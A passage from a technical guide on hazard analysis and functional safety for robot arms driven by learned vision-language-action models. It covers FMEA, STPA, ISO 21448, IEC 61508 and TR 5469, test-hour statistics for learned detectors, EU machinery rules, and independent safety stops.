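Some of their suggested remedies don't closely match the problems they are meant to fix. For incorrectly scaled data, for example, they recommend automating feature creation, which could automate the same mistake. The template is best treated as a set of questions. Its successor, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), adds a system-level hazard analysis before the first step, and a step for constructing the correct answers or rewards used in training. Its applications include a humanoid robot.

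The process analysis alone cannot show that a control worked. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional successful runs with greater variety. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the starting pose was changed. If a form listed "more varied data" as the control for both problems, the two entries would look equally convincing.

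A company that builds on a model such as OpenVLA can analyse its own fine-tuning and deployment in detail, but it did not collect the original data. Li and colleagues put the main public collection at roughly a million demonstrations from 21 institutions. For these earlier steps, the company depends on what the developer discloses, and it should mark the rest as unknown instead of making reassuring guesses.

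### Why the usual priority score misleads

Many FMEA forms end with a risk priority number, which is the product of scores for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, each usually from 1 to 10. Suppose the team scores the bleach 10, 2 and 3, which makes 60, and a dropped plastic cup 3, 8 and 4, which makes 96. The team would then deal with the cup first. The scores are only rankings, and a severity of 10 is not measurably twice a severity of 5, so the product has no clear meaning even for ordinary machines.

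These scores are even less reliable when the chain from camera to motor is learned. The occurrence score needs a failure rate that holds across scenes, and a learned chain doesn't have one. The detection score assumes that detection is independent of the failure, but a learned check may miss the bleach for the same reason that the robot picked it up. In that case, multiplying the scores gives credit for a check that fails when the model does. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews attempts to make the scoring less subjective with AI, but reports that language models give inconsistent scores that a human needs to validate.

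Schmitt and colleagues kept the priority number in their 2025 template and rewrote the criteria for all three scores in 2026. Better criteria should make teams more consistent, but they do not make the factors independent. IEC 60812 also includes a criticality matrix, which shows severity alongside likelihood. For the arm, it is simplest to sort the rows by severity and record the conditions under which each failure occurs and the device that would detect it without using the model. The required performance level still comes from the risk graph.

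## Finding unsafe commands when nothing has broken

A care worker types "put the kettle on the tray" and turns to the fridge. The kettle has just boiled, and the tray is 80 cm away along the counter. A resident is standing between the two, holding the counter edge for balance. The camera image is sharp, the model identifies the right kettle and the right tray, and the action chunk arrives on time. The robot's arm then takes the shortest path, which carries two litres of nearly boiling water over the resident's hands.

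The FMEA has no obvious row for this event because every part did what its designers intended, and no requirement specified that the arm should go around. An analyst could add "unsafe path" as a failure mode, but only after noticing that the path is unsafe.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding commands that are unsafe in context, even when no part has broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a problem of control, in which people and machines must keep the whole system within safe limits. In one of its examples, the legs of the Mars Polar Lander produced a false signal as they unfolded. Engineers knew to expect the signal, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. The software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines 40 m above the surface.

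### The four steps on the example arm

**Losses and hazards.** The analyst lists the losses to prevent, here injury to anyone in the kitchen, and then the system-level hazards. Leveson and Thomas define a system-level hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. One example is "the arm holds hot liquid above or beside a person". Under ISO 12100, the hot kettle itself is the hazard, so an analyst who uses both methods in one file should state which meaning applies. The list should have no more than about seven to ten entries and mention no components, because an entry such as "gripper failure" directs attention to one cause too early. Reversing each entry gives a constraint, in this case that the arm must not hold hot liquid above or beside a person.

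Next, the analyst draws the **control structure**, a diagram of what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists language-model agents as possible controllers, along with people, teams and ordinary programs. In the example arm, the person instructs the language model, which guides the action generator, which sends action chunks to the motion controller. The safety controller is outside this chain and can stop the drives directly.

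| Controller | Commands | Feedback it receives | Feedback it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Instruction, emergency stop | Sight of the arm | The path, before the arm moves |
| Language model | Next step, such as "carry the kettle to the tray" | One image a second, joint positions | Temperature and weight of the kettle |
| Action generator | Action chunk | The same image in encoded form, joint positions | Measured distance from kettle to hands |
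| Motion controller | Motor torques | Joint angles, 1,000 times a second | Anything about people |
| Safety controller | Protective stop | Laser scanner, joint encoders | What the gripper is holding |

The table already shows a gap, because the safety controller can detect a person but not a kettle, while the model that can recognise a kettle has no measured distance to anyone's hands. If the VLA produces no readable next step, the analyst should merge the language model and action generator into one controller, as in the earlier interface analysis.

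**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst then takes each command and looks for contexts in which it would lead to a system-level hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways this can happen. Applied to the example arm's command "carry the kettle", the four types look like this:

| Type | Unsafe context | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The kettle hangs over the counter, a resident reaches under it, and the model commands no further movement | Never hold a hot load still where people can reach under it |
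| Given when unsafe | A resident's hands are under the path | Never carry a hot load over or close to a person |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The carry starts before the gripper has a firm hold, or the chunk predates the arrival of the hands | Confirm the grip and a clear path first |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | The carry ends above the hands, or continues past the tray and pushes the kettle off the counter | End with the whole kettle on the tray |

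A motion command also has a size and a direction, so the analyst checks both. The arm may accelerate so hard that water slops out, or turn the spout towards the resident. An unsafe command stays on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work in the worst case. Here the usual safeguard, a protective stop, could itself cause the harm, because stopping halfway along the path leaves the kettle above the resident's hands.

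An analyst can use reaction times to determine which controller can enforce a constraint. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 2.4 m in the 1.2 s that may pass before a new image affects the arm's motion. Even if the arm drops old action chunks early, the hand covers 0.8 m. A model that recognised every hand perfectly would still be too slow to keep the kettle away from a hand that arrives during the carry. A faster device has to do that, or a barrier has to keep hands out.

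**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe command might occur, and how a safe command could still end in harm. For the carry over the resident's hands, possible explanations include:

- the training demonstrations rewarded short paths, and none had hands on the counter;
- the arm blocked the camera's view of the hands;
- the care worker's instruction said nothing about the resident;
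- the model commanded a detour, but the motion controller cut the corner while smoothing the path.

In a conventional controller, an engineer can look up the rule that chose the path and the stored position of the obstacle. A VLA has neither in readable form. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to reinforcement learning, also holds that analysts must reinterpret the method's steps for trained control policies. For the example arm, the first two explanations are therefore hypotheses to test. The maker can run the carry with a dummy hand in view, with the hand hidden and with no hand. If the path is the same in all three, better camera placement alone will not help.

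### Insufficient functions in ISO 21448

Car makers faced a similar problem with driver assistance, where a camera with no fault can still miss a pedestrian in low sun. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies rather than from faults, which fall under the ISO 26262 series. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings and that awareness comes from complex sensors and processing, as is also the case with a VLA.

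The standard distinguishes an insufficient specification from insufficient performance. The specification is insufficient if nobody required the arm to keep hot loads away from people. If that requirement exists but the model fails to detect a hand under a tea towel, its performance is insufficient. More training may fix the detection failure, but it won't reliably make up for a missing requirement. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use.

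ISO 21448 covers only series-production road vehicles, so robot engineers can borrow its reasoning but can't claim conformity. Similar ideas already appear in robot standards under other names. For instance, the footnote in the early ISO 13482 draft on sensors that fall short of PL e amounts to managing a performance insufficiency. Visage Technologies' *Functional & AI Safety for Off-Highway and Industrial Vehicles* argues that the EU Machinery Regulation requires the principles of ISO 21448 without naming it. That is a vendor's reading, and a maker should check it against the Regulation. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025, so its terms may change.

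### What robot studies have found

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses a prototype with two Franka arms that supports patients who cannot hold the position needed for a breast X-ray. Staff can't hold these patients because of the radiation. The researchers worked with radiographers and patient representatives to model the session in eight stages.

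They used SHARD, a variant of the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for the robot's own errors. In a HAZOP, a team applies guide words such as "more" or "late" to each intended function and considers what each resulting deviation would cause. They used STPA only for the radiographer and the patient. With it they found actions such as triggering the X-ray before checking that the patient is still, or moving before the robot has returned to its rest position.

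All 19 original requirements gained new conditions. SHARD alone led to ten of these revisions, STPA alone to four, and the two together to five. The team also added eight requirements. One original requirement was that the robot respond to the radiographer within one second. Under the revised version, the robot may act only once the patient is ready and in a valid posture, and the one-second limit applies after those checks. A kitchen arm told to "put the kettle on the tray" could use the same rule, with the time limit applying only after it has checked that nobody's hands are in the way.

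The study is based on a modelled workflow and expert judgement, and Stefanakos and colleagues have not yet tested whether the revised design prevents harm. They also did not apply STPA to the robot's controllers, so the results provide little evidence of how well STPA works on a chain of learned components.

*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) had divided the work in the same way. It found 41 hazards from user errors with STPA and 105 from robot errors with SHARD. The counts don't show which method is better, because each covered a different half of the problem. The review concluded that both methods could miss harm involving pets or relatives, as well as the long-term effects of repeated assistance.

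A fairer comparison would apply both methods to the same machine, but no published study seems to do this with STPA and FMEA on a robot arm. In the closest robot study, *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023), separate teams applied STPA and HAZOP to a driverless container carrier that shares roads with workers on foot. The teams took similar amounts of time and found mostly similar scenarios, including late commands and commands in the wrong order.

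The main difference, which would matter for the kettle, is that STPA gave the analysts a way to consider a machine that works as designed and still causes harm. A HAZOP team looks for deviations from the design intent, so it has no prompt to question the intent itself. However, the comparison was qualitative, and different people used each method, so differences in their skill may explain part of the result.

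*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with FMEA on safety-critical software. Participants who used STPA scored 12% higher for effectiveness on average but took 22 minutes longer. Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that STPA has taken much less time and far fewer resources than older methods, and that in every evaluation it found all the scenarios the older methods found and more. As Heikkilä and colleagues point out, the handbook gives no direct references for this. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that STPA helps analysts find some hazards other methods tend to miss, though the time and resources it takes vary.

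### Objections and replies

STPA produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that software and people do not fail at random, so a failure rate for them has little meaning. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cell venting once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The argument is strong for trained weights but weak for a relay, which does have a failure rate. The maker needs the PFHd of a protective stop and its required performance level, and STPA cannot supply either.

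Critics also object that nobody can prove an analysis complete. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe command provably complete, but this covers only the ways a listed command can be unsafe, not a controller the analyst forgot to draw or a context nobody imagined.

An analysis of a robot arm is especially likely to miss dangers that depend on physical proximity, which Leveson and Thomas acknowledge a control structure does not typically capture. The kettle's danger depends on where it is, and the analysis above caught it only because the system-level hazard mentioned "above or beside a person". A robot analyst should therefore keep a floor plan and a drawing of the arm's reach alongside the control structure.

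The usual reply is that STPA is iterative, so later steps expose earlier gaps. For example, if an analyst mistakenly records a command as feedback, the search for causal scenarios will normally still reveal the problem. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, also proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to guide beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers look for missing scenarios. Iteration and a formal structure make gaps easier to find, but they can't show that none remain.

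Much still depends on the analyst. Heikkilä and colleagues found that STPA required a significantly deeper understanding of the method than HAZOP did, and that it was hard to judge whether the control structure had the right level of detail. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends the method to also cover the development process and individual machine-learning functions. The extended version gave more comprehensive results than ordinary STPA, but took longer and was more complex to use.

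### Letting a language model write the draft

STPA is an obvious task for a language model because it requires so much writing. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 causal scenarios. In their tool, engineers define the losses, hazards and control structure. The model then drafts the rest of the analysis, and an engineer discards what is wrong.

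Two earlier evaluations reportedly found that only about half of the drafted output, or less, was correct. Those studies are old by the standards of the field, and current models probably do better. But a higher share of correct entries does not solve the harder problem of missing entries, because a reviewer can strike out a wrong entry more easily than notice that one is missing.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, describe typical errors in the drafts. A model may cite a safety standard that does not apply or does not exist, or write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Their tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and way the command can be unsafe, and the model must fill each slot or justify leaving it out. The tool then automatically checks the draft for vague wording, unverified standards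 and broken links between entries. It blocks the finished report until the draft passes or an engineer gives a written reason to override the checks.

On 20 adversarial test prompts, giving the model written rules raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, but a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not raise it. The score measures how the tool behaves, not how many real hazards it finds. Filling every slot guarantees only that the list covers the control structure it started from. If the engineer left the visiting grandchildren out of that structure, none of the 320 scenarios will include them.

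When an early version of the tool compared drafts from several models, it reported total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. Agreement can also be misleading, since models with similar training may overlook the same thing. That risk is greater if the drafting model is related to the one that drives the arm.

A structured prompt can widen the search. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) has a language model examine each command at three levels (task, environment and user) for four kinds of hazard (physical, psychological, operational and consequential). An analyst could use the same 12 combinations in a desk review. For "put the kettle on the tray", checking for physical hazards to the user should lead the analyst to ask who might be holding the counter. People who know the kitchen should write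 the losses, hazards and control structure before they see any draft, and then check every entry they keep.

### Choosing between FMEA and STPA

FMEA alone is enough for an arm that repeats a fixed program behind a fence, if the analyst has already checked the program for dangerous motions. STPA alone makes sense early in development, when the maker has a concept but no parts to list. A robot that takes instructions near people, or whose motion comes from a trained model, needs both. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* supports combining them because they cover different aspects of risk and can identify different causes and remedies.

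STPA should come first, because it determines what the protective devices have to do. Suppose it produces the constraint that the arm must not lift a hot kettle while anyone is within reach. The maker might enforce this with a temperature sensor in the kettle's base, a laser scanner and the safety controller. The FMEA then covers those devices. If the temperature sensor sticks at a low reading, the safety controller treats a boiling kettle as cold and lets the arm lift it beside a resident. A second sensor would reveal the fault, and the failure rates of both sensors go into the PFHd of the safety function.

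## Whether a learned component may carry a safety function

A camera with a trained network could tell a kettle from a saucepan and a hand from a tea towel, which a laser scanner cannot do. But if the network triggers the protective stop, it becomes part of a safety function, and the manufacturer has to show that it meets the grade required for that function.

### What IEC 61508 requires of software

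IEC 61508 grades software by how thoroughly its developers guarded against mistakes. The grade, called systematic capability, runs from SC 1 to SC 4 and expresses confidence that an element's design is sound enough for a safety function of the same SIL number. A SIL 2 protective stop normally needs SC 2 software. Two SC 1 elements can together count as SC 2 if they are sufficiently independent, but independence would be hard to argue for two networks trained on the same images.

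Part 3 of the standard, which covers software, requires developers to specify the software's safety functions and their systematic capability, and then to work through a series of life-cycle phases (IEC, 2010). Traceability connects the phases. An assessor should be able to follow a requirement such as "switch off the drives within 50 ms of a scanner signal" to a part of the design, to certain lines of code and to a test, and to follow any line of code back to the requirement it serves.

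The standard's tables also grade techniques by SIL. For example, tests that execute every statement in the program are highly recommended from SIL 2, and tests that take every branch are highly recommended from SIL 3. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission.

These tables grade "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. The entry concerns AI that corrects faults while the system is running, though people sometimes quote it as a ban on AI. The 2010 edition has no specific rule for a network that detects people.

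### Where a trained network fits

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, compares the standard's technique tables with AI software row by row. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged under the same title (2024). The comparison separates the ordinary software that runs a network from the trained model. The table below applies that distinction to a person detector for the example arm.

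| Requirement | Software that runs the network | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable safety requirements | Fits | Fits only where the output is a measurable quantity |
| Coding rules and a suitable language | Fits | Hardly applies, since nobody wrote the weights |
| Trustworthy tools | Certified conversion tools exist | Training relies on general-purpose software |
| Guaranteed response time | Fits | Fits if every image needs the same calculation |
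| Every statement and branch tested | Fits | Achievable, but shows very little |
| Functional and statistical tests | Fits | Fits if the test scenes match those in use |
| Formal proof | Possible for parts | Possible for some properties, hardly for the whole |
| Limits on size and complexity | Fits | Needs other measures, such as the number of parameters |
| Controlled modification | Fits | Fits, but retraining may alter the response to any image |

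The difficulty in the first row comes from requirements such as "detect every person". TR 5469 gives the example of a pedestrian in a wheelchair, whom a specification might easily overlook. In the care home, the specification would also have to cover a resident bent over a walking frame and one with a blanket round her shoulders. The maker could avoid some of this difficulty with a measurable requirement, such as that at least 50 pixels on a forearm-sized test cylinder return a distance within 3 cm of the true value. An engineer can trace and test that requirement whether or not the software behind it is learned.

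The row on test coverage shows that a network can satisfy a technique without gaining its usual benefit. In a conventional program, measuring coverage can reveal untested decisions, such as what to do when the scanner signal is missing. A typical image network performs the same multiplications for every picture, so processing one photograph of an empty kitchen can execute almost all of its code. Coverage would then be close to 100% even if the network had not been tested on any images of people.

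TR 5469 marks many techniques as applicable to AI, but this part of it covers elements that comply with existing standards. Marking most of the techniques as applicable doesn't show that a large trained model meets the standard. The remaining techniques are the ones an assessor would normally use to understand why the software behaves as it does.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 covers three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop a safety function. The example arm in its basic form is the second case. Wiring a person-detecting camera to the stop would put AI inside the safety function, which is the first case, and the language model that drafts an STPA falls under the third.

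The classification combines a usage level, which describes the AI's role, with a technology class. Class I technology can be developed and reviewed under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but additional methods can compensate for the shortfall. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces risk enough. The classes in the following table are judgements about the arm, and an assessor might disagree with some of them.

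| Level | Role of the AI | Example for the arm | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in the safety system | Network that detects a resident and triggers the stop | II at best |
| A2 | Works in the safety system without making its decisions | Network that checks the safety camera's lens for dirt | II |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Language model that writes code for the safety controller | II, if engineers can verify all the code |
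| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | Language model that drafts the STPA | II, if engineers check the draft |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | VLA whose errors place demands on the stop | III |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and behaviour control | Kitchen radio with voice control and no link to the arm | Any |

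The laser scanner, relays and conventional safety controller need no level because they contain no AI. Different layers of one product can belong to different classes. For example, the C++ library that multiplies the network's matrices may be Class I while the network is Class II or III.

The choice between levels C and D matters most for the VLA. TR 5469 identifies no adequate methods for a Class III model at level C, but existing methods suffice for a model of any class at level D. Level D is also the only level at which the scheme allows a model to keep learning during operation.

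A good argument for level C is that TR 5469's example of that level is a system that changes the demand rate on a safety function, as the VLA does with its 3.6 dangerous commands an hour. A maker could reply that the protective stop is rated for frequent demands, so its failure rate stays the same however often the model errs. If the VLA also runs on a separate computer and cannot alter the stop, level D seems defensible for blows and trapped hands.

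That reply does not work for bleach in a glass, because the stop can't detect the bleach, and segregating the learned component from the stop doesn't change that. The file should therefore argue for level D hazard by hazard and name the hazards that no conventional function covers. Freezing the weights would also be prudent in either case.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a simpler use of level D. The AI helps operators understand where leaking hydrogen is likely to spread, while an independent emergency shutdown system with conventional logic carries the safety function. A wrong prediction could mislead an operator, but the shutdown does not depend on the operator or the prediction.

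### A depth network that stops a warehouse robot

TR 5469 includes a worked robot example at level A1, with the learned part in Class II. A mobile platform carries materials around a warehouse, and its cameras feed a neural network that estimates the distance to each point in the image. Conventional software turns these distances into a 3D view, checks whether anything violates the safety zone, and if so sends a protective stop to the motor.

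The network only has to estimate distance, not recognise a person, judge whether the person is confused or decide what the robot should do. Engineers can test it by placing a box at 2.0 m, checking its answer with a tape measure and repeating the test in different light. The example then lists questions the maker must answer, including what counts as a correct output, whether the warehouse differs from the training scenes, and how the network's performance relates to existing standards for safety sensors.

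For verification, the example proposes measures at the level of pixels, images, sequences and whole data sets, along with independent review and a stopping rule fixed in advance. Several levels are needed because a detector could measure 99.9% of pixels correctly and still miss the same thin forearm in every image. The example lists categories of evidence but sets no numerical pass mark, so it shows how to structure the case for a stop function that relies on a learned component, but not how much evidence would justify PL d.

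For a robot arm at a kitchen counter, a similar network could monitor a fixed volume around the arm's path and stop the arm if any object entered it, whether a hand, a cat or a milk carton. The arm would stop unnecessarily more often than with a network trained to detect people, but developers would not have to specify every kind of person.

### How many test hours a low failure rate needs

A maker might propose to skip the arguments about software and simply run the detector until the evidence is overwhelming. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in N hours is then

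P(no failure) = e^(−λN)

After a test of length N with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate λ is the rate at which a test of that length would have only a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. This gives λ = ln 20 / N, or about 3/N.

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Where it applies | Failure-free hours | Robot-years of non-stop running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | Upper limit for SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 |
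| 10⁻⁶ | Upper limit for PL d and SIL 2 | 3 million | 342 |
| 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 option in the draft of ISO 10218 | 6.8 million | 770 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Upper limit for PL e and SIL 3 | 30 million | 3,400 |

A single dangerous failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/N, so the required test grows from 342 robot-years to roughly 540. The comparison with PFHd is also only an analogy, because PFHd is a hardware measure. Developers of light-curtain firmware rely on the specification, reviews and prescribed techniques rather than a three-million-hour test. A learned detector needs the large test because much of that evidence is missing.

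A fleet of a thousand robots running around the clock would accumulate three million hours in 125 days. Engineers can also stage demands instead of waiting for them. At 3.6 demands an hour, a rate of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour allows one failure in 3.6 million demands, and showing this takes about 10.8 million demands without a failure. One test rig that presents a dummy hand every ten seconds would need 30,000 hours to do this, and ten rigs would need about four months.

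The calculation depends on how well the test represents real use, and the staged test represents it poorly. Ten million presentations of the same dummy hand mostly show that the detector can find that hand. Real hands may be wet, gloved or under a tea towel. A fleet test has the same problem. Suppose the detector always fails on a particular patterned worktop found in one kitchen in 500. If the maker tests 342 robots in 342 kitchens for a year, there is about a 50% chance that none of the kitchens has the worktop. In that case the maker would see no failures during the test, but the detector would fail every day in the first kitchen that does have the worktop.

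Idle hours also inflate the total. The kitchen arm moves for about five minutes a day, so three million hours of motion would take nearly 100,000 robot-years. Somebody must also notice every failure. If the detector misses a hand and the arm passes 3 cm above it, an ordinary log may record the trip as normal.

The model must also stay the same throughout the test. If its weights change, its failure-free record restarts at zero unless the maker can show that the old evidence still applies. With four updates a year, about 1,370 robots would have to run continuously to finish each three-million-hour test by the time the next update arrives. TR 5469 makes a similar point about continuous improvement, which moves a function away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

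### How much safety credit to give

Safety credit means counting a component towards the required risk reduction. Engineers who would give learned components no credit can cite railways as an example. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the usual 80–99% accuracy of AI models with railway limits such as 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour for SIL 2. It gives obstacle detection on the track as a case where these requirements currently prevent the use of AI.

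Accuracy and failure rate have different units, so a detector's 99% accuracy does not show whether it meets the SIL limit. If the detector misses a person in 1% of images and the misses are independent, ten in a row would occur once in 10²⁰ sequences, far better than any SIL requires. In practice, the same person in the same odd posture may be missed in all ten. The maker therefore has to measure how long misses last and what conditions they share.

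Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, also warn against making a large general-purpose model the trusted core of a machine. They would place explicit interfaces around the model, check its outputs independently wherever engineers can specify what is correct, and keep a verified controller ready to take over. This is a research agenda, not a demonstrated route to certification, but it is more constructive than simply refusing the learned part any safety role, because evidence about that part can support the system's safety case without being its only basis.

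The warehouse depth network is the best example for supporters of narrow credit. Its output is a physical quantity, its failure is easy to define, and conventional software makes the final decision. A network that finds people is harder to specify, and one that judges whether a resident understands the robot is harder still. "Narrow" should therefore refer to the task and the conditions of use, so a small network with a vague task does not qualify.

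Others would give a learned component credit for risk reduction if a structured assurance argument links each safety claim to its evidence. TR 5469 outlines such an argument for three stages: acquiring data, deriving the model from data and human knowledge, and processing new inputs. At each stage, the maker names the properties the AI needs, such as robustness to dirt on the lens, then chooses methods and acceptance criteria for them. The overall argument must show that meeting these criteria makes the risk acceptable.

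The approach usefully combines kinds of evidence that are weak separately, such as scene coverage, a training FMEA and fleet hours, but no agreed formula converts the combination into a PL. Two assessors could disagree over whether the same argument supports PL c or PL d, and a well-written argument can make thin data look stronger than it is.

For the example arm, giving a learned component narrow credit at the lower grades seems defensible if the maker can measure the output and control the light and background. The evidence does not support using a learned detector alone for the kitchen's PL d and PL e functions, or giving the VLA itself any credit. A learned check can still run as an extra. TR 5469 places AI that clearly adds risk reduction at level C if its failure is not critical to acceptable risk. A bleach detector could serve this way in the kitchen, provided the locked cupboard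 remains the protection credited in the file.

### What a certificate on an AI camera covers

At least one maker reports a certified learned person detector. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced EN 61508 certification at SIL 1 for a camera sensor that detects people in a critical zone and stops the machine. Invanta calls it the first certified camera sensor of its kind. The announcement is evidence that such a product can be certified, but SIL 1 is below the PL d or SIL 2 default for a protective stop at the packing bench, and further below the requirement for the kitchen functions that need PL e.

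LUIS's *The world's first safe AI camera* advertises a different product, which distinguishes people from other obstacles and warns a vehicle's driver. The safety feature it describes is functionally safe communication with the vehicle. Such communication can ensure that a warning arrives intact, but it cannot supply a warning if the network misses a person.

A buyer should therefore read the certificate itself and the safety manual, starting with the exact safety function. "Detects a person and switches off the output" covers much more than "switches off the output when the detection software requests it". Other points to look for are:

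- the SIL or PL, the systematic capability and the edition of the standard;
- the size, distance and posture of the people in the detection claim;
- the permitted light, background and mounting position;
- the version of the weights, and what happens to the certificate after an update.

If the certificate covers only the camera's electronics, the integrator still has to justify using the network for a safety function. A detector certified for upright adults in a warehouse would need new evidence that it can detect a resident leaning over a counter.

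### The next edition of IEC 61508 and the TS 22440 series

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still applies. National committees voted on a draft of the new software part between February and May 2025 (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2025). IEC registered the final draft on 1 June 2026, and voting closed on 13 November (IEC, 2026). IEC has not yet listed the new edition as published. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

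The software part adds requirements for regression testing and for developers' offline tools. It also moves the analysis of software failures earlier, to the architecture phase, when engineers can still change the structure easily. In the general part, IEC uses the term "software technology class" to clarify the scope for AI.

According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the British page for comments on the draft, the draft general part applied to Class I software and, in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, to Class II. It offered no such route for Class III. A note added that SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, which is another reason to check what a SIL on an AI camera refers to. The final wording may differ.

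TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, has three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second as guidance, which a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing. The third, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples of application. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, and no later stage seems to have followed.

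If IEC publishes the new edition in early 2027 with the draft's wording, the standard will refer makers of Class II components to requirements that are still being prepared. Until those requirements are final, TR 5469 can help makers organise the evidence, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements to certify against.

### What EU law adds from 2027

Under the new Machinery Regulation, makers cannot on their own assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, even by following a harmonised standard. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must take part through type examination, approval of the maker's quality system or examination of the individual unit. The same rule applies to a learned safety system built into a machine, but it covers only that system.

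The Regulation also sets requirements for control systems with evolving behaviour and varying autonomy. They must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for one year. The movement space is easy to define for a fixed arm, but the task is harder to define for a robot that accepts any sentence as an instruction. The verbs, objects and places listed in the robot's limits of use therefore also serve to define its task for the purposes of the Regulation.

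It is less clear whether a network with frozen weights is "self-evolving". A narrow reading covers only systems that change after sale, so a frozen detector would not need the special procedure. A broader reading includes behaviour that emerged through training. A maker who plans to use a learned detector for a protective stop should settle this with a notified body before building the product, because changing procedure late could delay the sale by months. If conventional devices perform all the safety functions, the VLA does not trigger this procedure merely by moving the arm.

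Under the AI Act, an AI safety component is high-risk if it belongs to a product covered by the listed EU laws and that product must undergo third-party assessment. A learned protective stop could therefore fall under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also seems to have removed machinery from the products to which the Act's technical requirements apply directly, leaving the Commission to add corresponding requirements under the Machinery Regulation. The maker should confirm this in the consolidated text, but neither change postpones the Machinery Regulation's own requirements, which apply from January 2027.

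## Safety functions that limit or stop the robot whatever the model commands

A maker who cannot grade the learned chain can put graded safety functions between it and the motors. The VLA may command any motion, but the motors carry out only what those functions allow. The light curtain on the press works this way, since it stops the ram when a hand is in the die, regardless of why the hand is there.

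The example arm has a safety path separate from the one between the VLA and the motors. A laser scanner measures where people are, the joint encoders measure how the arm is moving, and a safety controller compares both with fixed limits. If the arm exceeds a limit, the safety controller makes the drives brake the arm and then cuts the power that produces torque. The stop signal bypasses the VLA and the motion controller, so neither can cancel it.

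| Safety function | Measurement | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed monitoring | Joint encoders | Tool speed of 1.0 m/s |
| Work-area limit | Joint encoders | Edge of the counter |
| Protective stop | Laser scanner | Person closer than the separation distance |
| Force limiting | Joint torque | Permitted contact force |
| Monitored standstill | Joint encoders | No movement while somebody loads the tray |

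These functions need no training data because every limit is a physical quantity. They cannot detect bleach in a glass, so the software that checks the model's plans has to catch that hazard.

After a protective stop, the motion controller should discard the rest of the action chunk. Otherwise, the arm would resume an outdated motion when the stop is released, because the VLA computed the chunk for a scene without the person who caused the stop.

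### Shared parts that defeat the separation

Leaving the VLA ungraded is defensible only if no single fault can both cause a dangerous command and disable the stop. Shared parts can break that condition in several ways:

- **Cameras.** If the stop relies on the VLA's camera, steam on the lens hides a resident from both.
- **Computers.** *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) describes how overheating or a power cap slows the processor, lengthens inference and makes actions staler. On a shared computer, the same heat could delay the safety check.
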